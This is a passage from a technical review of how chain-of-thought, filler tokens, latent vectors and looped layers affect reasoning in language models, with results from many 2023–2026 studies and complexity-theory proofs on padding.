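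Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME. Random tokens, repetitions of the question, and an empty chain gave similar results. The models still answered 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, with the largest model scoring highest. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model on any benchmark. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as an empty chain did, and accuracy on the AIME fell to zero.

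He, Fan and colleagues describe the 13% to 33% as the share of problems that need no chain, but it is a lower bound on what such models can do in one pass. Nobody knows the ceiling of MATH-500, so the theorem does not determine how far accuracy must fall. The models are also forced to answer after thousands of dots in place of their reasoning, a situation their training may never have included. Results for the four replacements agree to within 11 points, which suggests that the oddity of any one of them is not the main cause of the drop, but all four involve a forced answer. A model trained to answer these problems immediately might do much better.

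The finished chain usually states the answer somewhere, and a model can find that sentence whatever order the sentences are in. Cutting the chain short supports this explanation. When Qwen3-32B had only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain on the 2024 AIME, it got 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems right, and the retained part already contained the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The order may still have mattered a great deal while the model was working out the answer, which shuffling the finished text cannot test.

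The drop in accuracy from shuffling the tokens is just as hard to interpret. The correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the scrambled chains, but a model has little to identify a bare "12" as the answer among thousands of scattered tokens. An appendix to *Ceiling of a Task* proves that two transformers can write identical chains, yet after a shuffle one keeps perfect accuracy while the other falls almost to chance. The drop is therefore evidence of how the model reads its chain, not of anything about the chain itself.

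### Models that have to answer in one pass

One way to avoid the problem of the forced answer is to test a model that always answers in one pass. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, reads a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 738 questions with reliable answers and measured how much reasoning another model, Qwen3.8-27B, used on each. Jev was right on 99% of the questions where Qwen used fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning and on 50% of those where it used more than 4,000.

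Qwen3.8-27B couldn't answer 92 of the 738 questions in a single pass, and Jev got 74% of those right. Some of those correct answers were luck, since the options were sometimes only yes and no. Even so, whether a question needs a chain of thought seems to depend on the model as well as the question.

Yang and colleagues also gave Jev logs of people joining and leaving projects, and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. With 16 changes to combine, accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. Jev answered every question correctly once the other people's entries were removed, so it could combine 16 changes in one pass. Replacing those entries with ordinary essay text of the same length brought accuracy to 99%, even though the person's own entries were still far into a long text. Jev failed on the full logs because it mixed up similar records, not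 because it ran out of serial steps. Writing out a list of the relevant entries would also solve this problem.

Many exam questions need hardly any written steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited three models without built-in reasoning to 32 tokens per answer. They still scored between 68% and 95% on MMLU and ARC, two collections of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. This test only approximates answering in a single forward pass, because 32 tokens allow up to 32 passes.

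Recall helps much less with a puzzle in *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026). Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees all the links and the end of one path, and has to name the first point after the centre on that path. The paths look alike near the centre, so the model can only beat guessing by tracing the links, and the length of the paths determines how many steps that takes.

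A small transformer trained only on correct final answers learned to trace three steps in one pass. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B traced five after similar training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, traced five with its reasoning turned off and seven when the prompt included worked examples. These figures are generous because Xu and colleagues counted a trace length as solved if accuracy was detectably above chance for at least one number of paths. Models that learned to write out the trace could follow 20 steps after only 20 rounds of training.

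The low numbers seem to come more from the limits of training than from those of the architecture. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, but models trained on five could then handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead in one pass, because their training included easy cases as well as hard ones. When only the final answer counts and every case is hard, a network that has learned half the method scores no better than one that has learned nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive upper limits on the opaque serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models from the architecture alone, and a trained model may be far below those limits.

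For the strongest current models, the available measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra had an estimated time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning. With reasoning and tools, public models reach up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

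The longer horizon is roughly 40 to 110 times the shorter one, but the chain of thought accounts for only part of the difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which a model works through in many steps with tools. The model can run a program and read the error message, which gives it information that reasoning alone might not. The 27 hours are also the best result among public models, and that result may not be Astra's.

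The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its serial depth for a model. METR tries to leave out tasks that people could easily split up, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging, where each repair exposes the next fault, so the steps depend on one another. But a half-hour task that a model completes without writing anything may involve far fewer dependent steps for the model than for a person, because the model can recall or work out in parallel what the person has to do in order.

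## Writing down intermediate results, and whether they have to be correct

A chain of thought adds both serial depth and memory, and some problems need much more of one than the other. The five-cup puzzle takes many steps in a row but hardly any memory, while the project logs that Jev misread required a written list more than extra steps.

### How much a token holds

A token chosen from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log₂ V bits, and n tokens carry at most n times that. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) puts the limit at about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000, just enough to distinguish all the whole numbers below 100,000. The vectors inside the network can hold far more. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, a ratio of roughly 2,700 to 1.

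The larger figure is the maximum capacity, and a network may use only a small part of it. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) therefore counts only the coordinates that carry information and the number of values that the network can tell apart in each. Ordinary language also uses its small capacity inefficiently. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* calculates that 281 bits would fit into 17 tokens, but in its tests the most compact wording that a model could read reliably took about 20 tokens for each item to be remembered.

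A narrow record is still enough when the next step needs only a small result, such as a carry in long multiplication.

### Written values as variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a model uses the intermediate values it writes. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on two tasks. The first was long multiplication. The second was to find the largest possible sum along a path through a grid of numbers, from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The standard method is to compute a best total for each cell by adding the cell's own number to the larger of the best totals above it and to its left.

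The model had trouble multiplying two three-digit numbers without a chain of intermediate steps, but with one it was nearly perfect even on larger numbers. Deleting words such as "carry" from the training examples, leaving only numbers and symbols, did not reduce its accuracy.

They then changed one number in a chain and let the model continue. To work out 8493 × 7, the model first computes 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. They changed that carry to 4, which makes the next step 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65 and the product 59471 instead of 59451. The model wrote 59471, so it had used the altered carry.

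This worked less often in multiplication than on the grid. The most common reason it failed was a shortcut. When the model multiplied 7967 by 1, it copied the number and ignored the altered carry. A value can therefore appear in the chain without affecting anything after it.

The form of the recorded results mattered much less than the amount of work each pass had to do between records. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single vector that encoded the whole number, accuracy in multiplication hardly changed, though it fell by 9% on four-by-five grids. When they then merged neighbouring cells, so that up to three steps of the grid method fell between records, accuracy on larger numbers dropped almost to zero.

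These results come from one small model and two tasks with a fixed procedure. Every training example showed correct steps, so copying the last written value was always correct, and training never rewarded the model for checking it.

### Feeding back vectors instead of words

If a vector can replace a written number, perhaps the model doesn't need to write at all. Ordinary generation feeds back only the chosen token, which discards whatever else the last layer's vector represented, such as several plausible next steps (*The Weight of Silence*, 2026). Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps as vectors. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds the last layer's vector straight back in as the next input. Each vector takes a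 full forward pass and returns to the first layer, so it adds serial depth just as a written token does.

Training starts with written chains, then replaces the first written step with one or two vectors, then the second, and so on until no written steps remain. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this way on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles solved by finding a path through linked statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including for two controls that had the same gradual training but no vectors fed back.

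| Between question and answer | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Vectors fed back (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| A fixed "pause" token, same gradual training | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Nothing, same gradual training | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Nothing, trained on answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

On ProsQA the vectors beat written steps, but the controls did almost as well as the vectors, so most of the gain came from the gradual training. Hao and colleagues did find signs that the vectors keep several paths open at once, whereas a written chain commits to one. On GSM8K the vectors scored about ten points higher than the pause token, though written steps were still better.

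Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut on four larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, by replacing the intermediate steps for each question with those from a different question. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU fell by 19 to 50 points when the steps were written, but never by more than 3.4 points when they were vectors. The vectors evidently contributed little to these answers. But MMLU questions often need few steps, and the models had learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles, so the test is weaker evidence about problems that a model cannot solve without intermediate steps.

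Vectors may also be a less reliable memory over many steps. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model had to apply an operation to a hidden state repeatedly and then report the result. When only vectors passed from step to step, accuracy was 1% to 6% beyond two steps. *SCOPE* concludes that the state had to be tied back to discrete tokens to be preserved. Tokens may help because picking one rounds off small errors that would otherwise build up from one vector to the next.

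### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers, which OpenAI reportedly used for part of GPT-6 Astra, add depth within a single pass by repeating some of their layers. Their effective depth is the number of layers before the loop, plus the repeated layers times the number of rounds, plus the layers after it (*One Model to Loop Them All*, 2026). In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model of 3.5 billion parameters with two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after, which gives an effective depth of 132 layers at 32 rounds. They trained it with a random number of rounds for each text so that users could choose the number later. More rounds raised scores on reasoning tests, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, kept rising after scores on easier questions had levelled off.

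*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the Ouro models, which run their whole stack of layers four times. Versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. Looping helped the models combine the facts they had stored, but their storage capacity stayed at about 2 bits per parameter.

However, repeating a layer helps less than adding a new one. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained looped and ordinary models with the same effective depth and compared how well they predicted text. They found that r rounds of a block are worth about r^0.46 separate blocks, so four rounds are worth about 1.9. A model with 410 million parameters and four rounds did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary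 one with a billion. This doesn't contradict the Ouro results, because a looped model can save parameters and still waste training compute. The comparison also doesn't show whether looping helps reasoning more than it helps prediction in general.

Each round also doesn't necessarily advance the computation. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many looped models each layer's output settles to a fixed value over successive rounds. After that, further rounds change nothing, so an effective depth of 132 overstates the number of useful steps. The extra rounds still take time because each must wait for the one before, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software stores separate keys and values for every round.

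So intermediate results need not be written as text, but text has been hard to outperform at the scales tested in these experiments. These results don't establish whether the text has to be correct.

### Traces from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid, using intermediate steps that had nothing to do with the question. The steps came from A*, a search algorithm that scores each cell it reaches by adding the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score from a list of candidates, marks it as closed and adds its free neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal. A trace of the search records each of these operations with the cell's coordinates and both distances, so a program can check every line.

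The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. A network trained only on the mazes and their solutions solved 10% of new mazes of the same kind. Another, also trained on the correct traces, solved 79.9%. A third was trained on the same mazes and solutions, but with each maze paired with the trace from a different maze. It solved 83.3%, though none of the traces it produced was valid. The gap was much wider on mazes from another generator, where the network trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and the one trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%.

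This is a serious problem for the idea that chains help by storing results, because the record of a search through one maze can't supply the intermediate results for a different maze. Yet the swapped traces did help, since the network without traces did far worse. When only some of the traces were swapped, accuracy first fell and then rose again as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that this is because consistency matters more than meaning. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy without making the traces more meaningful. It raised the network with swapped traces from 83.3% to 99.5%. On the second kind of maze, it raised the network with correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

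Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from this and similar work that researchers should stop describing intermediate tokens as thoughts. They accept that the tokens raise accuracy. They suggest, in what they call speculation, that the tokens act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, even if it means nothing to a person. They also object to reading "aha" in a chain as a sudden insight, since the next pass differs from the previous one only by that extra token.

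That last argument is weaker than it seems, because a token can have a large effect on later passes whether or not it marks an insight. A transformer moves from one step to the next by producing one more token, and in the multiplication experiment, changing one digit was enough to change the product.

The maze result also has a gap. The answer is a long sequence of moves, and the network generates each one in a separate pass with access to the earlier moves, so even with a useless trace it has many serial steps in which to solve the maze. By the reasoning in *Ceiling of a Task*, tokens that don't depend on the question cannot themselves add serial depth. The benefit of the swapped traces must come from something else, such as the extra positions or easier training, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

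### Correct answers with invalid steps

A task whose answer is a single number closes that gap. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including Palod and Kambhampati, who also worked on the mazes, used iGSM, a collection of artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in a manatee. Each problem comes with a complete list of the dependencies between quantities, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer lies between 0 and 22. They trained 124-million-parameter networks on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23 operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A network that always answered 0 would get about 15%.

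| Traces in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From another problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Here the swapped traces were no better than no traces. The network trained on them solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, so correct traces could add little there. Its accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations, as expected if it had to work out the whole answer without a usable record. Correct traces added 74 percentage points over no traces at 15 operations, but only 40 at 23, because the network with correct traces often failed at that length too.

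The scrambled traces show that a useful trace doesn't have to be valid. To scramble a sentence, the researchers shuffled its tokens together with those of its neighbours. The networks learned to write the same kind of jumble followed by orderly sentences, and none of their traces passed the check. Even so, with 10% of the sentences scrambled they did as well as with correct traces, and with 30% scrambled they still did far better than the network without traces. The rest of the trace was intact, and the jumble still contained names and values that later passes could read.

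Even the network trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20, and 31.6% at 23. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of correct steps on problems harder than those in training. Similarly, only about half of the maze networks' correct solutions to the hardest mazes had a valid trace.

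The check found no arithmetic errors in the traces behind the 31.6%, so the figure does not mean that nearly a third of the answers were lucky guesses after bad arithmetic. Almost half of these traces contained text that the program could not parse, and in most of the rest a step used the wrong quantity. For example, if two quantities both equal 21 and a step adds the wrong one to 18, the result is still 16 modulo 23, but the trace is invalid because the problem called for the other quantity. The same mistake could lead to a wrong answer in a problem where the two quantities differ.

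Small networks and artificial tasks make this kind of study possible because a program can check every step and the researchers know everything the network saw in training. One clear case is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that only valid steps can raise accuracy. But it doesn't show how common the effect is in large models, which learn from a vast amount of human text before they learn to reason at length. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the most capable systems. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, on the mazes. Although the task was still a maze, this result makes the effect less likely to be peculiar to networks trained from scratch.

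### Recovery from inserted errors

Reasoning models can recover from a false step, unlike the small model that multiplied with the wrong carry. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut off the chains of nine open models at five different points, inserted text such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and let each model continue eight times. In most cases the models recovered almost completely. Two of the strongest, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with reasoning in between. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well.

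Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. For example, when the false fact was about multiplying by 9, one model wrote that this was "not quite right" and went back to the problem. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt. The share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after the insertion often helped a little, and it helped a great deal when the insertion was the start of reasoning on an unrelated topic. When that kind of insertion came early in the chain, adding "Wait" raised the share of logic problems that the models solved in most attempts by 20.5 percentage points.

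Rewording the chain was more consistently harmful than inserting a false fact. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far without changing its content. The paraphrase sounded more certain, and the models continued in the same tone, expressing about half as much doubt as usual and making more mistakes. Several models' reasoning also became about 60% shorter. In the multiplication experiment, the wording around the numbers made no difference because the procedure was always the same. On an open-ended problem, a word such as "wait" can determine whether the model checks its last step or builds on it.

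The test was fairly easy because it used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and most insertions changed one step and left the correct reasoning before it in place. The false steps also came from a different model, and models may be better at spotting another model's mistakes than their own.

Recovery also took extra tokens. After a wrong step, most of the models wrote 8% to 32% more than in their original chains, and they wrote at least 50% more after the Wikipedia paragraph. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after almost any insertion, including a correct step.

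## Filler tokens as extra positions without content

In the maze experiments, a trace from a different maze raised accuracy even though it held no results for the maze being solved. A row of dots is a stricter test of the effect of extra tokens alone, because it holds no results for any question. Some transformers still answer certain questions more accurately after a row of dots. Circuit complexity theory allows this gain but limits it, because dots add room for parallel computation but no serial depth.

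### How a dot can take part in a computation

The network processes a dot like any other token. In every layer, attention can bring information from the question into the dot's vector, and later positions, including the one that produces the answer, can attend to the result. Halfway through the network, the vector at a dot may therefore hold a fact or a partial sum, although the text shows only a dot.

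The dots have to come after the question because a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a word in the middle of the question can't attend to the words after it. Without filler, only the last position or two can attend to the whole question, and one of them also has to produce the answer. Twenty dots add twenty positions that can each attend to the whole question.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues describe the gain as extra width in *Think Before You Speak* (2023). A model with L layers computes K vectors per layer for K tokens. Adding M filler tokens raises this to K + M vectors per layer, but the number of layers is still L. If the model writes M tokens of its own instead, it can carry out roughly M × L operations in sequence. In a 48-layer network, writing 100 tokens raises the longest sequence of dependent steps to about 4,800, while adding 100 dots leaves it at 48.

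The depth stays the same even if the model generates the dots itself, because a token that is always a dot carries no result back to the first layer.

A puzzle called 3SUM shows what dots can do within these limits. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, gave a network a list of digit strings and asked whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. With one dot for each pair of strings, the method is:

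1. In one layer, each dot's position reads two strings and adds them. The dot for 73 and 27 gets 90.
2. In the next layer, each dot's position looks for a third string that brings its sum to zero. For 90, that string is 10.
3. In a later layer, the answer's position checks whether any dot has found a match.

A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs and 220 triples, but the method still takes three steps because the model processes all the dots at the same time.

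### What the theorems say about padding

Theorists call blank tokens of this kind padding. A polynomial number of them keeps a transformer inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved the converse: with enough padding, an idealised transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰. (They use a version of the class in which one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths.)

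The proof starts from an older result that any problem in this class can be written as a logical formula. The formula's variables stand for positions in the input, and it can express that a property holds for some position, for every position or for most pairs of positions. The formula for 3SUM has three variables and is true if there are positions i, j and k whose strings add up to zero. The padding has one token for each combination of values, so 12 strings and three variables need 12³ = 1,728 tokens. A token's place in the padding determines its combination, much as a three-digit number determines its three digits.

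Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula at every token. To find out whether some k works for a given i and j, an attention head averages the results from the 12 tokens that share i and j but differ in k. If the average is above zero, at least one k works. The number of layers needed depends on how deeply the formula nests its quantifiers, not on the length of the input.

This result doesn't show that the padding was necessary, since a transformer without it might be just as powerful. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows that padding does add power when the network's numbers have a fixed number of bits. With polynomially many pause tokens, such networks can solve everything in AC⁰, the smaller class without majority gates. In the construction, each gate and each wire of a circuit gets its own pause token,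 and two layers of the network compute one level of the circuit. The first layer copies values to the wires, and the second combines them at the gates.

Without pause tokens, these networks can solve only some of the problems in AC⁰. For some fixed k, circuits with at most about nᵏ gates can simulate all of these networks on inputs of length n, but for every k, AC⁰ contains problems that need larger circuits. This argument allows the network to have different weights for each input length. If a single procedure has to generate all the weights, London and Kanade's separation is weaker. It then holds only at a fixed depth and needs more than polynomially many pause tokens.

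At logarithmic precision, transformers with pause tokens again compute exactly the functions in TC⁰. It is not known whether transformers without pause tokens can also compute all of these functions, because nobody has proved comparable lower bounds on the size of TC⁰ circuits. London and Kanade also proved that, at fixed precision, pause tokens cannot fully replace layers. For any number of layers, some deeper network can solve problems that no network with that many layers can, even when both have polynomially many pause tokens.

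Results like these often depend on how theorists idealise the network. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that padding removes most of this dependence. A padded network of constant depth reaches AC⁰ with fixed precision and TC⁰ with growing precision, as long as each vector has enough bits to tell the positions apart. This holds regardless of the vectors' width and whether attention spreads out or goes only to the best match. They conjecture that networks without padding fall short with either kind of precision.

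Depth still matters. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a padded network can find routes in a directed graph if it also repeats a block of layers a number of times proportional to log n. Such a network could also follow the five cups, in far fewer sequential rounds than a chain with one step per swap. Under standard conjectures, a written chain of polynomial length is more powerful still, but the model has to generate its tokens one after another.

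The theorems allow the number of padding tokens to grow as any power of the input length. London and Kanade warn that a real gain may require orders of magnitude more pause tokens than input tokens, but experiments with large models have mostly used no more than a few hundred.

### Early experiments

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots, and Kshitij Sachan ran similar tests. According to Pfau and colleagues' summary of the results, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with dots than when they answered immediately.

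Goyal and colleagues suspected that a model has to learn to use the extra positions. They trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on web text in which a special pause token, inserted at random places, made up about a tenth of each sequence. They trained the models further on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer. The larger model beat an ordinary one on eight of the nine. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 on a test of common sense. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

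When pauses appeared only in the later training, the gains were smaller and less frequent, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Plain dots did not help the ordinary model, as in Lanham's tests. Ten pauses worked best on GSM8K, and with 50 the gain disappeared.

Pfau and colleagues found a much larger effect on 3SUM, using a four-layer network with 34 million parameters. With six strings, the network learned the task with or without dots. With 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, which is close to chance, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long.

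To test whether the dots took part in the computation, "Let's Think Dot by Dot" froze the trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots. This fits the pairwise method, since the network had roughly n² dots for n strings but only about half that many pairs to add.

The network learned to use the dots only when it also trained on examples with a written list of all the pair sums. These made up half of the training examples, and the other half had dots. When every example had dots, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, the same as without dots. The text at a dot is the same whatever the network computes there, so training on dots alone gives no direct signal about the pair sums.

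Training on written chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help models use filler either, because a model cannot carry out such steps in sequence over a row of dots. Most human reasoning in text is serial in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They expected models to benefit if the training data included enough parallel solutions.

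London and Kanade also needed extra help when they trained two-layer networks to compute parity on strings of up to 300 bits. No version beat chance when trained only on the final answer. They then trained the network to compute at each pause token whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, as in the circuit for the light switch. This version did best, while accuracy without pause tokens fell to chance by 100 bits.

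The comparison isn't quite even, because the network without pause tokens was trained on running parities instead. Only its last position had access to the whole string, so it could not have computed the other labels. A third version had no pause tokens but gave every position access to the whole string, and it stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. Much of the benefit of pause tokens may come from having more positions with access to the whole string.

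### Large models that use dots without special training

Newer models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Ryan Greenblatt found this in commercial models. In one result, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts rose from 18% to 34% with a count from 1 to 300 before the answer. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in open models, where they could also examine the vectors at the filler positions.

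They gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which has had reinforcement learning for long reasoning, four kinds of question:

- one fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93;
- the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon;
- a letter from a name that the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana;
- a small system of equations with invented variable names and some irrelevant variables.

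For example, if bec = 50 and cad = 2·bec − 21, what is 2·cad − 29? The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and 129 in turn. The prompt contained five worked examples in the same format and an instruction to give only the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
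| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off, and fell when the filler was very long. Filler before the question did not help. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task but nothing on addition.

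Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also gained from filler when Brauer and colleagues turned off its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on the two-fact problems and from 31% to 46% on the equations. When they asked it to generate the filler itself, it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

Without filler, the position that produces DeepSeek V3's answer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, peaking at layer 40. With filler, it directed only 3–4% to the question and 13–18% to the filler. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another, so the answer's position received information about the question mainly through the filler dots.

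To find out what the model computed at the dots, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's output function to a vector from an earlier layer to see which token it would produce. When a question asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine, 77 and 35, the first number typically appeared at the first few dots and the second at later ones. Their sum, 112, appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

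They also built a procedure that recovers intermediate values without access to the question. It collects the tokens that the logit lens finds unusually often across the filler and passes the top 50 to another language model, which guesses the values. The right values were among its top guesses in 82–94% of the problems the models had solved. Part of this success came from clues in the token list, such as the names of elements. Without those clues, recovery of both numbers in DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums fell from 82% to 36%.

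A value can be present without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues next changed the values. They ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the keys and values stored at the dots for one question with those from the other. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations it rose from 236th to 15th place, but the model gave it only 6.4% of the time.

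The effect also came mainly from specific dots. On the two-fact task, transplanting all 53 filler positions moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting just the 12 positions where the logit lens most often found the first fact moved it up by 65, while transplanting the other 41 moved it by only 12.

Brauer and colleagues tested the model on 500 systems of equations under each of three conditions. Without filler, the intermediate values formed one after another at the answer's position, in successively later layers. With 25 dots, they formed in the same order by layer but at many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This suggests that filler spreads an ordinary single pass over more positions rather than working like written reasoning. However, the evidence is an overall pattern on one task and doesn't prove that the two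 methods are different.

### When the choice of filler matters

The choice of filler made little difference in those experiments, except for scrambled sequences. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found a much less regular pattern. They tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication, arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in code. They reported gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table shows some results with counting from 1 to 100 as the filler, after ten worked examples.

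| Model | Arithmetic: without | Arithmetic: with | Multiplication: without | Multiplication: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The largest apparent gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite being told to answer immediately. The experimenters discarded those attempts, so the remaining ones were probably on easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent written reasoning by supplying the start of the answer line.

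They also compared 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, random digits, animals, colours and the NATO alphabet. For Opus 4.5, nearly all of them helped and none did harm. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the ranking depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. The fillers that did the most harm with no examples helped the most with five or ten. The differences between fillers were most extreme for Qwen3.5-397B. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy on multiplication by 1.5 points from 90.6%, while animal names reduced it to zero because the model stopped giving short answers and produced very long outputs.

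Training did little to strengthen the effect. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and let it choose among the fillers. On multiplication it soon settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruit, but it did almost no better with these than without filler. Training it on worked examples with filler did not produce a lasting benefit either.

### Rival explanations of the gains

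Filler could raise accuracy in at least three ways. The network may use the extra positions for computation on the question. The filler may instead change how attention is spread, or where the answer appears in the text, without any such computation. It may also change how the model responds, as the animal names did.

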